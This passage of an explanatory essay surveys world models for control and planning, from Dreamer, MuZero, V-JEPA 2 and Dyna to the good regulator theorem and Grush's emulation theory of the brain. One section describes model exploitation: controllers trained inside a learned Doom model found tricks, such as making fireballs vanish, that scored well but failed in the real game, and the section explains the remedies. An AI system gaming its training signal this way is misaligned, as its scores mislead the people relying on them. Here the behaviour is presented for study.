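The idea of a controller that learns with the help of a learned model is old. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces it to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work in 1990. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, described the third version of a system called Dreamer, which works as follows:

1. The agent acts in a game or other task and stores its observations, actions and rewards.
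2. It trains the world model on sequences from this store.
3. It picks states that the model has assigned to stored observations and runs the model forward from each for 16 steps. The policy chooses every action, and the model predicts the next state and the reward.
4. It improves the policy on these imagined sequences.
5. It acts with the improved policy, which leads it into new situations and so supplies new data.

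"Imagined" means only that the model runs off-line, with no observations coming in and no actions going out.

The latent state consists of a memory *h*, which carries information forward from earlier steps, and a code *z*, which describes the present. An encoder, *q*(*z* | *h*, *x*), computes *z* from the memory and the current image *x*, while a predictor, *p*(*z* | *h*), uses the memory alone. These closely resemble the Kalman filter's update and prediction steps. Dreamer corrects the state with each new image when it acts, but runs only the predictor when it imagines, like a Kalman filter with its gain set to zero.

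Training reduces three losses, or measures of error:

*L* = *L*(prediction) + *L*(dynamics) + 0.1 *L*(representation)

*L*(prediction) = −ln *p*(*x* | *h*, *z*) − ln *p*(*r* | *h*, *z*) − ln *p*(*c* | *h*, *z*)

*L*(dynamics) = max(1, KL[*q* ‖ *p*]), adjusting only *p*

*L*(representation) = max(1, KL[*q* ‖ *p*]), adjusting only *q*

The prediction loss is small when the state gives high probability to the actual image, reward *r* and continuation flag *c*, which records whether the episode continued. An outcome given a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one given 0.01 adds 4.6. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the mismatch between two probability distributions. The dynamics loss moves the predictor towards the encoder's codes, and the representation loss, which has a smaller weight, makes the codes easier to predict. The network could make prediction trivial by removing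 all information from the codes, so training ignores any mismatch below 1.

Step 4 trains two more networks. The critic estimates the value *v* of each state, and the actor is the policy. For each imagined step, Dreamer computes a target return

*R* = *r* + *γc*[(1 − *λ*)*v* + *λR*′],

where *γ* is the discount factor, *R*′ is the same quantity one step later, and *λ* sets how much weight the imagined rewards get relative to the critic's estimate. After the last step the critic's estimate stands in for everything that would follow. The critic's loss is −ln *p*(*R* | state), which moves its estimates towards these targets. The actor's loss is

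−[(*R* − *v*)/*S*] ln *π*(*a* | state) − *ηH*,

where *π* is the probability of the chosen action *a*, *S* is a scale that keeps large returns in range, and *ηH* is a small bonus for varied behaviour. If the critic expected 5 and the imagined sequence returned 7, the update makes the action more likely. If it returned 4, the update makes the action less likely.

With one set of settings, Dreamer did well on more than 150 tasks, from Atari games to simulated robots. In the video game Minecraft, where a player has to obtain a series of tools before reaching a diamond, every trained Dreamer agent found diamonds within 100 million steps. During play, the actor responds to the current state without looking ahead. Imagined futures affect the game only through the changes they made to the actor during training.

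### Training entirely inside the model

Dreamer 4 removes the first step of the cycle. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained it on 2,541 hours of recorded human play of Minecraft. The agent first learned to predict the recordings, then to imitate the players, and then to improve on them in imagination. It had no contact with the game until the test. In 1,000 test games of an hour each, it made an iron pickaxe in 29% and obtained a diamond in 0.7%. An agent built on a large pretrained vision-language model and trained only to imitate the recordings made the pickaxe in 11%. During the test, a fixed series of prompts helped Dreamer 4 somewhat by leading it through the subtasks on the way to the diamond.

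The same group checked the model by letting a person play inside it. The player could complete 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, compared with five in the best rival model. But Dreamer 4's model uses only the last 9.6 seconds of play, and inventory items sometimes changed into others.

Training robot policies in learned world models has so far produced useful but uneven gains. In *World-Gymnast* (2026), training in a world model gave better results than training in a conventional software simulator on three of four real-robot tasks. *WorldArena 2.0* (2026) reports that policies trained in learned models improved on their starting point but performed worse than policies trained in the test simulator itself. That gap is unsurprising, since the latter were tested in the same environment they had trained in. On a real robot lifting a bottle, two learned models raised task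 progress from 10% to 25% and 30%. In *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026), training with feedback from a world model raised average success on four real-robot tasks from 43.4% to 75.1%.

### Searching before each action

Other systems run the model each time they choose an action, as predictive controllers in refineries do. The best-known early example with a learned model is MuZero, which Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues introduced in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019). Its model consists of three functions. The first turns past observations into a hidden state. The second takes a hidden state and a possible action and returns a reward and the next hidden state. The third takes a hidden state and returns a value and a policy, which is a set of probabilities for the next move. Before each move in a board game, MuZero follows 800 lines of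 play through this model, extending the promising ones further, and tends to choose the move it has examined most.

In chess and shogi, MuZero matched AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind program, and in Go it played slightly better. MuZero searched with a learned model in place of the game rules that AlphaZero used. Search mattered less in the Atari games, where MuZero played well even when it examined only one line of play, so by the end of training its policy network had already learned much of what searching would have added.

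Meta's *V-JEPA 2* brings this method to physical robots. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) first trained an encoder on more than a million hours of internet video by hiding parts of each clip and predicting their features, the numbers the encoder turns an image into. They then froze the encoder and trained a second network on under 62 hours of video of a robot arm, along with the arm's movements. The second network predicts the next frame's features *ẑ* from the current frame and an action. It is trained to minimise the sum of absolute differences |*ẑ* − *z*|, where *z* is the encoder's output for the actual next frame.

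A person sets a task by giving the robot a photograph of the desired result. The planner samples possible actions, predicts the features that would follow, and measures how far they are from the features of the photograph. It then samples again around the best candidates. After ten rounds of 800 samples, the robot carries out one action, takes a new image and starts again. Computing each action takes about 16 seconds. The same procedure with Cosmos, a model that generates video, took four minutes per action and never completed a pick-and-place task.

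The group tested the planner on robot arms in two laboratories that had supplied none of the training data, and compared it with Octo, a policy trained by imitation. Each figure below is an average over ten trials in each laboratory.

| Task | V-JEPA 2 with planning | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
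| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

These results depended on some human help. For pick-and-place, a person supplied two intermediate photographs as well as the final one. The researchers also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked, because the network has to infer from the image which way the arm's axes point.

Its successor, *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026), needs only the final photograph. Its models have up to 8 billion parameters and were trained on 15,022 hours of video from 12 kinds of robot. On a real arm, larger models were more successful at grasping, lifting and placing objects. The smaller models often opened the gripper by accident and dropped the object. Only models with at least 2 billion parameters kept it closed until the task was done.

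### Mixing real and imagined steps

Richard Sutton's Dyna, published in 1991, combines real and simulated experience. After each real step, the agent updates its value estimates and its model. Before the next one, it picks some situations it has already met, uses the model to predict the result of an action in each, and updates the value estimates with the same rule.

In a corridor of ten squares with a reward at the far end, Dyna can reduce the number of walks an agent needs to learn. Under the simplest learning rule, each update passes value back by one square. Only the last square has a value above zero after the first walk, the last two do after the second, and the first square gains value only after the tenth. With Dyna, enough imagined steps after the first walk can carry the value all the way back before the agent moves again.

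*WorldSample* (Xue, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar mixture to a real robot arm. The arm learned five tasks, including inserting a part and assembling one, from 20 human demonstrations and its own trials. In parallel, a video model took each real attempt, altered the actions slightly, and generated what the cameras would then have seen. A separate network judged whether each generated attempt had succeeded. The arm's average success rate was 82%, compared with 56% for the same kind of training with real attempts only, and average training time fell from 83 to 64 minutes. Assembly remained hard, with success rising from 10% to only 42%.

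Xue and colleagues also limited the influence of the generated data. They gave it less weight while the policy was still uncertain and balanced generated successes and failures. Without such limits, errors in the generated attempts can make the critic overestimate the value of some actions, and these overestimates carry into its later training targets.

### Errors that build up

A world model that runs for many steps takes its own output as its next input, so each error carries into the next prediction. In the unstable plant from the section on predictive control, any deviation doubles at every step. An error of 0.01 in the starting state becomes about 10 after ten steps, even if the model is perfect. A learned model's slightly wrong outputs may also look unlike anything in its training data, which makes its later predictions worse.

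Planners such as V-JEPA 2 limit prediction errors by taking a new image after every action, but Dreamer's imagined sequences get no such correction. Hafner and colleagues therefore start them from recorded situations and, in the 2023 version, stop after 16 steps. Training can also make a model less sensitive to its own errors. V-JEPA 2 and RoboJEPA are trained on sequences in which the network's earlier predictions replace some of the real frames, and Dreamer 4 adds a little noise to the past frames on which each new prediction depends.

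### Policies that profit from the model's mistakes

Training and planning both select whatever scores best in the model, so they favour actions whose results the model overestimates. Random errors would do limited harm if the agent chose its actions independently of them. Suppose that a planner compares 100 plans, each really worth 10 points, and that the model's estimates have independent, bell-shaped errors with a typical size of 1. The winning plan's estimate will be about 12.5, or almost 14 if the planner compares 10,000 plans. The more thorough search raises the estimate but not the plan's real value. Researchers call this model exploitation.

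The classic example is *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018), which used a scenario from the video game Doom in which the player must dodge fireballs for up to 2,100 time steps. A world model learned the game from 10,000 rounds of random play. A controller with only 1,088 parameters then trained entirely inside the model, using a procedure that repeatedly varied the parameters and kept the variations that survived longest.

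In early runs, some controllers moved in a way that kept the model's monsters from firing for a whole round. Others made fireballs vanish as they formed. Neither trick works in the real game. The training procedure kept whatever scored well, so the tricks arose without any intention to cheat. Ha and Schmidhuber had also made them easier to find by giving the controller the model's internal state as an input, which a player of the real game never sees.

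To fix this, they made the model less predictable by raising its temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into each predicted step. They trained controllers at several temperatures and tested each one in the real game.

| Temperature | Average survival in the model | Average survival in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 steps | 193 steps |
| 1.00 | 1,145 steps | 868 steps |
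| 1.15 | 918 steps | 1,092 steps |
| 1.30 | 732 steps | 753 steps |

The controller with the nearly perfect score in the model did slightly worse in the real game than random moves, which survived 210 steps. The vanishing fireballs are a better example of exploitation than this result, because at a temperature of 0.10 the model's monsters didn't fire whatever the controller did, so any controller would have scored well. Too much randomness made the imagined game too hard to learn from, and only tests in the real game showed which temperature was best.

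*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) formally defines the problem. A model is exploitable if it ranks one policy above another when the real environment ranks them the other way round. The Doom model was exploitable in this sense if it ranked a controller that extinguished fireballs above one that dodged them. The paper proves that such exploitation is essentially unavoidable when the set of possible policies is large, though under a looser definition there is a "safe horizon" within which an agent can avoid it. An agent trained in an exploitable model can still perform well, because a model that ranks two bad policies in the wrong order counts as exploitable even if the policy it ranks highest is excellent.

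World models for robots still make mistakes that a policy could exploit. *DreamTrue* (2026) tested models that generate video of a robot's actions and found that existing ones often showed the task completed after the gripper had missed the object. A policy trained in such a model would be rewarded for those misses. Further training on the effects of alternative actions cut the average error in predicted success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points. *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) found that, on real robots, policies trained with a model that followed the given actions more closely had success rates 12 to 24 percentage points higher on four tasks. Each rate comes from only 25 trials, so the smallest difference is three trials, but success rates were higher on all four tasks.

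Several precautions are now common. Designers keep imagined sequences short and start them from real situations, as Dyna did. Dreamer 4 penalises a policy that strays far from the recorded players' behaviour, and WorldSample alters real actions only slightly, so both stay near the data. *Dream-MPC* (2026) reports that predicted and actual returns differed little for a planner that looked a short way ahead and replanned at every step, but it checked this on only one simple task, swinging up a jointed pendulum. The paper also suggests training several models and distrusting plans on which they disagree.

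### Good control from a model that resembles little

All these precautions either make the model's predictions more accurate or keep the agent where they are already accurate. MuZero is the main reason to doubt that resemblance to the environment is what makes a world model good for control.

| System | What its model has to predict |
|---|---|
| Dreamer | The observation, the reward and whether the episode continues |
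| V-JEPA 2 | The encoder's features of the next video frame |
| MuZero | The reward, the value and the policy |

*H-JEPA* (2026) points out that models of the V-JEPA family have no decoder, the part that turns a state back into an image, and no model of reward. MuZero predicts rewards and has no decoder either. Its loss adds up three errors over *K* = 5 steps of play, with a small penalty for large network parameters *θ*:

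*L* = Σₖ [reward error + value error + policy error] + *c*‖*θ*‖²

MuZero's training loss has no term that compares the hidden state with the board. Schrittwieser and colleagues write that this state has "no semantics of environment state attached to it", and that the agent can invent whatever internal rules lead to the best planning. They build on earlier work on value equivalence, which requires only that a sequence of actions earn the same total reward in the model as in the real environment.

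Suppose a warehouse robot can reach its charging dock by either of two straight aisles of equal length, one lined with paint and the other with timber, and loses one point per step. A model could use the same hidden states for both aisles, namely four steps left, three steps left and so on. It would predict every reward, every value and the right move, which is always "forward", but it would not represent which aisle the robot was in. It would therefore fail once the warehouse began to penalize spilled paint. A model with a decoder, which must also reproduce the camera image, would probably keep the aisle in its state, since the shelves take up much of the picture.

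The warehouse model still seems to resemble the world in Beisbart's sense. On his account, each state of a simulation may stand for a whole class of states of its target, provided that the order is right, and "three steps left" does follow "four steps left" in both aisles. But the model is then a simulation of the distance to the dock, because the reward determined what it would simulate. MuZero's hidden states may resemble the game even less, because its loss doesn't require two routes to the same position to lead to the same hidden state.

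There is also evidence that resemblance helps. When Hafner and colleagues removed Dreamer's learning signals one at a time on 14 tasks, its performance depended mostly on the signal from reconstructing the observation and much less on those from reward and value. Zholus and colleagues found that the models with the smallest errors over imagined sequences were also the best at planning robot tasks. Both results concern models that learn from a broad stream of images, so they may show only that reconstruction is a good way to learn from plentiful data. Resemblance in the details was not essential even in the Doom experiment. The system's image compressor often got the number of monsters wrong, yet the best controller survived longer in the real game than the previous leader's 820 steps.

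The warehouse robot gives a reason to doubt that coupling a model to the world makes it an instance of what it models. The robot's model is connected to cameras and wheels and steers the robot perfectly, but it may model only a count of steps. Successful control is therefore poor evidence that the controller contains a copy of the process it controls. It may still be evidence that the controller contains some model, since several theorems are claimed to prove that any sufficiently good controller or agent must contain one.

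## Does a controller have to contain a model of what it controls?

The best-known of these theorems comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) claimed that successful regulation requires a model, and they thought neuroscientists could infer from this what a brain must do. If they were right, and if a model always meant a running simulation, every good controller would already simulate its plant. It would then be hard to say what a simulation gains by being connected to a plant.

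### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby consider a system that can be in any of several states, each with a fixed probability. A regulator responds to the state, and the state and the response together determine an outcome. They count a regulator as successful if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible, which they measure by entropy:

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*,

where the sum runs over the probabilities of the outcomes. The entropy is zero when the same outcome always occurs and one bit when two outcomes are equally likely.

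*A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* gives an example with three equally likely states, three responses and three outcomes, here called A, B and C.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response 1 | A | B | C |
| Response 2 | C | A | B |
| Response 3 | B | A | A |

Suppose the regulator gives response 2 in state 2 and response 3 in state 3, but in state 1 it gives response 1 or 2 with equal probability. The outcome is A five times in six and C otherwise, so its entropy is 0.65 bits. If the regulator always gives response 1 in state 1, the outcome is always A and the entropy is zero.

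The proof generalises this improvement. If a regulator mixes responses that lead to different outcomes in the same state, it can always lower the entropy by favouring the outcome that is already more common overall, so an optimal regulator never mixes such responses. It could still choose at random between responses 2 and 3 in state 2, since both give A, but Conant and Ashby call this unnecessarily complex. The simplest optimal regulator always gives the same response to the same state. The theorem proves only this, and "being a model" means only that the response is a function of the state.

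The function can be constant. If response 1 gave A in every state, a regulator that always gave response 1 would be optimal and as simple as possible, so it would count as a model of the system even though it ignored it. The entropy measure is also odd, since a thermostat that reliably heated a room to 350°F would score perfectly. The "every" in the title is too strong, because Conant and Ashby admit that some optimal regulators, the unnecessarily complex ones, are not models.

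*Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, a 2021 post by John Wentworth, adds that the proof gives the regulator the state of the system directly, so the regulator has nothing to infer. The theorem is easy to repair by giving the regulator only data from which it could infer the state. But the repaired theorem shows only that the regulator behaves as if it infers the state and then acts on it, not that it actually makes the inference.

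Wentworth then proves a version in which the regulator does have to contain a model. The regulator receives information in two parts and must store something from the first until the second arrives. It stores as little as it can while still deciding optimally. The second part can pose many different problems, varied enough that any two different beliefs about the system would call for different decisions in at least one of them. Under these conditions, what the regulator stores must correspond exactly to the probabilities of the system's states, given the first part of the information.

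Suppose a ship's navigator leaves a note for her relief, who will then receive orders to sail to one of a hundred ports. The shortest note that works for every order gives the ship's position and its uncertainty. If the only possible order were to drop anchor, she could leave the note blank. So the variety of possible tasks makes a model necessary, and an ordinary thermostat has only one task.

### Integral control and the internal model principle

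Conant and Ashby considered error feedback a primitive kind of regulation, because the regulator can't respond until an error has occurred. A cow's brain can raise her heat production after her blood cools, but nerves in her skin detect cold air and prompt the same response earlier. Feedback can still remove a steady error completely, and another theorem describes what a controller needs in order to do so.

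Suppose a lamp beside an incubator raises its temperature 3°C above the target. The controller stores a correction *u*, also in degrees, so the error is *x* = 3 + *u*. Every minute it subtracts half the error from the stored correction:

*u*(next) = *u* − 0.5*x*.

The correction goes from 0 to −1.5, −2.25 and −2.625, and the error falls from 3 to 1.5, 0.75 and 0.375. The correction settles at −3 and the error at zero. This is integral control, which uses an integrator like those in the flight examples. After the system settles, the lamp no longer affects the thermometer reading, but the controller still holds the −3 that cancels the lamp's effect.

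Francis and Wonham's internal model principle, published in 1976, generalises this case. *The Internal Model Principle*, an online explanation, gives the usual wording as a feedback regulator must "incorporate a dynamic model of its environment in its internal ...", and adds that every word needs a footnote. The environment here is the source of the disturbance. A constant disturbance *w* follows the rule *w*(next) = *w*. When the error is zero, the integrator follows the same rule, *u*(next) = *u*, and in this sense it contains a model of the disturbance.

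Other disturbances need other models. If the lamp's effect grew by 0.1°C every minute, this controller would leave the incubator 0.2°C too warm for as long as the growth continued. A second integrator would remove the error. To cancel a daily cycle completely, the controller would need an oscillator with a period of 24 hours.

The principle applies only if the controller removes the error completely and keeps doing so when the plant changes slightly. The simple cruise control described earlier had no integrator and kept a small error on the hill. With a light sensor on the lamp, a controller could apply −3 at once without an integrator. But if the incubator's cooling system weakened to 80% of its strength, that controller would leave an error of 0.6°C. The integrator would move to −3.75 and remove the error.

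This is a better argument than Conant and Ashby's for the view that control requires simulation, because the integrator has a state that follows the disturbance. But the integrator's model is just one number and the rule that the number stays constant. It contains nothing about the incubator's walls, air or heat loss, so the principle does not show that the controller simulates its plant.

### The Watt governor

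The philosopher Tim van Gelder argued in 1995 that a good controller may represent nothing at all. His example was Watt's governor for the steam engine. The engine turns a vertical spindle with two hinged arms, each carrying a heavy ball. As the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and a linkage closes the steam valve. If *s* is the speed of the spindle, *l* the length of an arm and *θ* its angle from the vertical, then

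d²*θ*/d*t*² = *s*² sin *θ* cos *θ* − (*g*/*l*) sin *θ* − *r* d*θ*/d*t*.

The rotation pushes the arms out, gravity (*g*) pulls them down and friction (*r*) slows them. Arms 30 cm long settle at 48° when the spindle turns at 7 radians per second and at 59° when it turns at 8.

Van Gelder compared the governor with an imaginary computer that measures the engine's speed, checks it against the target, calculates a valve setting and adjusts the valve. The governor does not work through these steps. Its arms affect the engine while the engine affects the arms, and their angle corresponds to a particular speed only once both have settled. He concluded that "representation" is too simple a concept for this relationship and suggested that cognition might work in a similar way.

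William Bechtel replied that the arm angle does represent the speed. The valve can't respond directly to the flywheel's speed, so Watt's mechanism converts it into an angle that can move the valve. Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio objected instead that the governor is a poor guide to cognition. It is always in contact with the speed it regulates, whereas people often think about things that are absent or don't exist.

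Bechtel seems right that the angle stands for the speed, since the valve uses it that way. But a sensor reading also stands for a quantity without being a model of the plant. The arms do not predict how the engine will respond to a heavier load. The governor does not contradict the internal model principle either, because it leaves a standing error. Under a heavier load the engine needs more steam, so the valve has to stay further open. For that, the arms have to hang lower, which they do only if the engine runs more slowly.

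### Models that an observer can attribute

In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove a theorem that covers such devices by changing what it means to have a model. They treat the agent and its environment as two deterministic machines that interact in discrete steps. The agent acts according to its current state, the environment changes and sends back a sensor reading, and the agent's state changes in response. An observer chooses which combinations of agent state and environment state count as good. The agent is a good regulator if some of these combinations form a set that the pair never leaves once inside.

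An agent has a model if an observer can assign a belief to each of the agent's states. A belief here is the set of environment states that the agent supposedly considers possible. The beliefs must change after each action and sensor reading as a careful reasoner's would, except that the agent may forget things.

According to the theorem, an agent is a good regulator exactly when an observer can interpret it as having such beliefs and as acting so that, by its own beliefs, it keeps meeting its goal. The observer gets these beliefs from the set that the agent and environment, as a pair, never leave. Each agent state is assigned all the environment states that occur with it in that set. Because the pair stays in the set, the environment's next state is always among those in the agent's next belief.

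By this definition, even the programmer's thermostat has a model. Its code has two states, on and off, and it keeps the house between about 64°F and 66°F. The temperature could be almost anywhere in that range in either state, so the thermostat's belief is practically the same in both. Virgo and colleagues give a more extreme example, a doorstop, which has only one state, so its belief never changes. They call such models trivial and contrast them with a detective's, whose beliefs change with each clue. They offer no measure of how trivial a model is.

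They also emphasise that the model belongs to the observer as much as to the agent, and that another observer could attribute different beliefs to the same machine. Their theorem therefore applies to every good regulator, but it gives no reason to think that a regulator runs a simulation. Unlike Conant and Ashby, they do not advise designers to begin by building a model.

### Models in an agent's choices

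The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour does not require an internal one. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, argue against this for agents that can achieve many different goals. They assume an environment with finitely many states and fixed rules, where the agent always observes the current state and can reach any state from any other. The agent receives a goal of up to *n* steps and follows a deterministic policy. For every such goal, its chance of success must be at least 1 − *δ* times the best possible chance.

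Richens and colleagues define a world model as an estimate of the environment's transition probabilities, the chances that an action in one state leads to another. They recover these probabilities by giving the agent goals with two incompatible options. Suppose a robot has to push a door ten times, and its first action commits it to the door opening either at most *k* times or more than *k* times. If each push has a 70% chance of opening the door, a competent robot chooses "more than 6" when *k* is 6 and "at most 7" when *k* is 7. The switch between these values shows that the probability is about 70%. The robot has to return to the closed door before each push, which is one reason every state must be reachable.

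For a transition with probability *P*, the error of the estimate is at most

√[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*))].

With *P* = 0.5 and *δ* = 0.1, the bound is 0.075 for goals of 100 steps and 0.0075 for goals of 10,000 steps. The policy of an agent that can handle long tasks must therefore contain very accurate information about its environment. This does not hold for agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. A robot that always chooses the action most likely to open the door on the next step may behave the same way whether that action works 70% or 90% of the time. Richens and colleagues prove that no procedure can recover the transition probabilities from such an agent.

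They also tested the method in an artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The trained agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumptions, but the average error still fell as they learned to handle longer goals. This is encouraging, though the environment was tiny and the agents could see all of it. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) argues for the same conclusion in environments that are only partly observable and not deterministic.

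*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) also drops these two assumptions and requires the agent to do well only on average over a set of tests. Each test asks the agent to bet on whether an event will follow a sequence of actions. If the event has an 80% chance, betting against it wins 20% of the time instead of 80%, a loss of 75% of the best possible success rate. An agent whose average loss on such bets is 3% can therefore bet wrong at most 4% of the time.

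Memory becomes necessary when two different pasts look the same in the present. Suppose a robot faces a closed door that it may have locked earlier. A push opens the door 80% of the time if it is unlocked and 20% of the time if it is locked. If the robot's memory is the same in both cases, it must bet the same way on whether a push will open the door, and its loss averages 37.5% over the two cases whichever way it bets. If the tests include enough such pairs, a robot with a low average loss must remember whether it locked the door.

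Nayebi's "memory" is whatever information about the past the agent's choices depend on, so the theorem identifies which pasts an agent must distinguish. Even a perfect agent's ordinary bets reveal only whether an event's probability is above or below one half. To estimate the probability, an analyst has to make the agent choose between betting on the event and entering lotteries with known odds. With ten lotteries whose odds are evenly spaced, a perfect agent's choices give an estimate within 0.05 of the true value.

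The tests also determine which distinctions the agent needs to make. For example, Nayebi's theorem would require the warehouse robot from the previous section to tell its two aisles apart only if some test depended on the difference.

### Reading off a model and running one

The roll autopilot's stored gain yields a model of the aircraft only when combined with the designer's goal. The autopilot multiplied the bank error *e* by 0.2 to get the aileron angle *d*. Suppose an engineer finds this gain and assumes that the aircraft obeys d*p*/d*t* = *ap* + *bd*. If she knows that the designer wanted a roll acceleration of 2*e* − 2*p*, she can calculate that *a* = −2 and *b* = 10. But if the designer had wanted *e* − 2*p*, the same gain would imply that *b* = 5. Richens and colleagues' method similarly needs both the policy and the goals.

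Their theorem also applies to any policy that performs well enough, however the agent produces it. The policy could be a printed table that lists the right action for every possible history and every goal. An analyst could recover the transition probabilities from this table and run a simulation with them on her own computer. The table itself would predict nothing, and its entries would not change as the world changed. Richens and colleagues accept this kind of limit. They say their theorem proves only that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it, for example to plan.

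Such a table would be far too large to build for any interesting environment. A real agent needs something more compact, and running a model forward is an efficient way to arrive at the same choices. This is a good practical reason to expect very general agents to use simulations, but it depends on limits on memory and computing time that the theorem leaves out. Wentworth's version accounts for memory use, but it only requires the regulator to store an estimate, not to run it forward.

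Successful control therefore does not show that a controller simulates its plant. We know from their programs that the observers and predictive controllers described earlier run simulations. Conant and Ashby hoped their theorem would prove that the brain does too. Finding out whether a brain runs such simulations takes experiments on what happens inside it, especially when sensory signals arrive late or not at all.

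## Forward models and the emulation theory of the brain

Reaching for a cup is a control problem with a delay, like dosing insulin, but the delay is a fraction of a second instead of hours. The arm is the plant, the brain's motor centres are the controller, and the sensors are the eyes and the receptors in muscles and tendons that signal where the limbs are, a sense called proprioception. Miall, Christensen and colleagues (2007), in *Disruption of State Estimation in the Human Lateral Cerebellum*, put the delay in correcting a movement by sight at about 100 to 300 ms. The University of Edinburgh's lecture slides *Computational Thinkers* give at least 200 ms for proprioception. Yet people seem to correct fast reaches within the first 70 ms.

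Suppose that a hand is 20 cm from a cup and that every 50 ms the brain commands a movement covering half the distance it senses. With instant feedback, the distance would fall to 10, 5 and then 2.5 cm. If the feedback is 150 ms old, the brain senses 20 cm when it sends each of its first four commands, so each one moves the hand 10 cm. After 200 ms the hand is 20 cm past the cup. The corrections are also late, so the hand goes 25 cm too far, swings back to 30 cm short, and keeps swinging more widely.

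The brain could avoid this by subtracting the movement it has already commanded, much as an insulin controller can subtract the insulin that has not yet taken effect. This subtraction is a very simple forward model.

### Grush's emulator

The philosopher Rick Grush built a general theory on this idea. Grush (2004), in *The emulation theory of representation*, calls a forward model an emulator and describes its work in a sequence that resembles a Kalman filter:

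1. The motor centres send a command to the muscles and a copy of it, the efference copy, to the emulator.
2. The emulator updates its estimate of the body's state and works out what the senses should report from that state.
3. When the real sensory signal arrives, the brain corrects the estimate by a fraction of the difference between the signal and the prediction.
4. The motor centres use the corrected estimate to choose the next command.
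5. To imagine a movement, the brain keeps the command from reaching the muscles and sets the fraction in step 3 to zero. The emulator then runs on efference copies alone, and its mock sensations are the imagery.

Signals like the efference copy are common in animals. *A primer on corollary discharges* (2026) lists examples from nematode worms and crickets to bats and humans. In simpler nervous systems, these signals mainly filter out sensations the animal causes itself and hold back reflexes, so finding such a signal does not show that it drives a model of the body.

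Grush describes two ways to build an emulator. One is a lookup table, a memory of past commands and the sensations that followed, from which the brain retrieves the closest match. The other is an articulated model, which has a component for each important variable of the body, and these components affect one another as the variables do. For example, one group of neurons might fire faster as the elbow straightens and excite a second group that stands for the arm's rotational inertia, because a straight arm is harder to swing.

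For a familiar reach, an articulated model and a lookup table could give the same prediction, but they would differ if the person picked up a hammer. The articulated model could increase its value for inertia and get many new movements roughly right, whereas the table would need new entries for them. Only the articulated model clearly counts as a simulation of the arm, because its successive states track the arm's. A table that maps commands directly to sensations need not have such states. Grush assumes that the brain uses something closer to an articulated model, but he treats this as an empirical question.

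Either kind has to keep learning, since limbs grow and muscles weaken. Grush uses this to explain why some amputees can't move their phantom limb. These people had often lost the use of the limb before the amputation, so on his account the emulator had months to learn that commands don't move it. He offers this only as a possible explanation, and his source for the pattern is a personal communication.

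### Imagery as a flight simulator

A rival account, called the simulation theory, holds that imagining a movement means running the motor centres with the muscles disconnected. Much of the evidence fits both theories. Imagined movements take about as long as real ones, and people have the same top speed whether they imagine moving a finger back and forth between two targets or actually do it. Brain scans during imagery show activity in several motor areas and the cerebellum, though usually not in the primary motor cortex.

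Grush objects to the rival theory on the grounds that a command to a muscle is not a sensation, and only a body or a model of a body can convert one into the other. He compares his own theory to a pilot in a flight simulator, who moves the controls and sees the instruments respond. He compares the rival theory to a pilot who waves her hands and feet with neither an aircraft nor a simulator attached. Evidence from people with paralysed phantom limbs supports him, since they can still plan a movement but feel nothing happen when they try to carry it out.

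*An introduction to the main principles of emulation* (Grush, 2002), which presents an earlier version of the theory, describes a machine that shows the scheme works. Bartlett Mel built this robot, called Murphy, in the 1980s. Murphy watched its three-jointed arm through a camera and had to reach objects without hitting obstacles. While it moved by trial and error, a grid of 64 × 64 units learned how each command changed the picture. Murphy could then disconnect the arm and camera, try out movements on the grid until one reached the target, and carry out the successful sequence in one go. This emulator had components only for the pixels of the image, not for the elbow or the hand, so the same unit could show a finger and then an obstacle. Like the world models described earlier, it allowed Murphy to plan well without an engineer's model of the arm.

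There is some evidence that people's visual imagery also depends on motor commands. Mark Wexler and colleagues asked people to rotate a shape in their minds while twisting a handle. The participants did much better when the two rotations went the same way. One would expect this if the brain rotates an image by issuing the command that would turn the object.

### Experiments on reaching

Grush's main evidence about movement is a 1995 study by Daniel Wolpert, Zoubin Ghahramani and Michael Jordan. When people moved a hand without seeing it and then estimated its position, they overestimated how far it had moved. This error grew as the movements lengthened from half a second to one second, and shrank for longer movements. The pattern was the same whether a force helped the hand, a force resisted it or there was no force.

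Wolpert and colleagues compared three explanations: the brain uses only sensory signals, only predictions from its commands, or both, combined in a Kalman filter. Only the filter reproduced the rise and fall in error. Early in the movement, its estimate depends on a slightly wrong prediction, so the error grows until sensory signals reduce it. This is good evidence that people combine prediction with feedback, but weaker evidence about how they do it, because any mechanism that relied on prediction early and on the senses later might produce the same curve.

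Force-field experiments test whether people learn to anticipate a disturbance. In data shown in *Reward Based Motor Adaptation Mediated by Basal Ganglia*, people moved a handle to a target 14 cm away and usually missed by no more than 2 or 3 mm. At trial 300 the handle began to push sideways, with a force that increased with the hand's speed. Errors jumped to 25 or 30 mm and fell to near zero within about 25 trials. When the force stopped, people made errors in the opposite direction.

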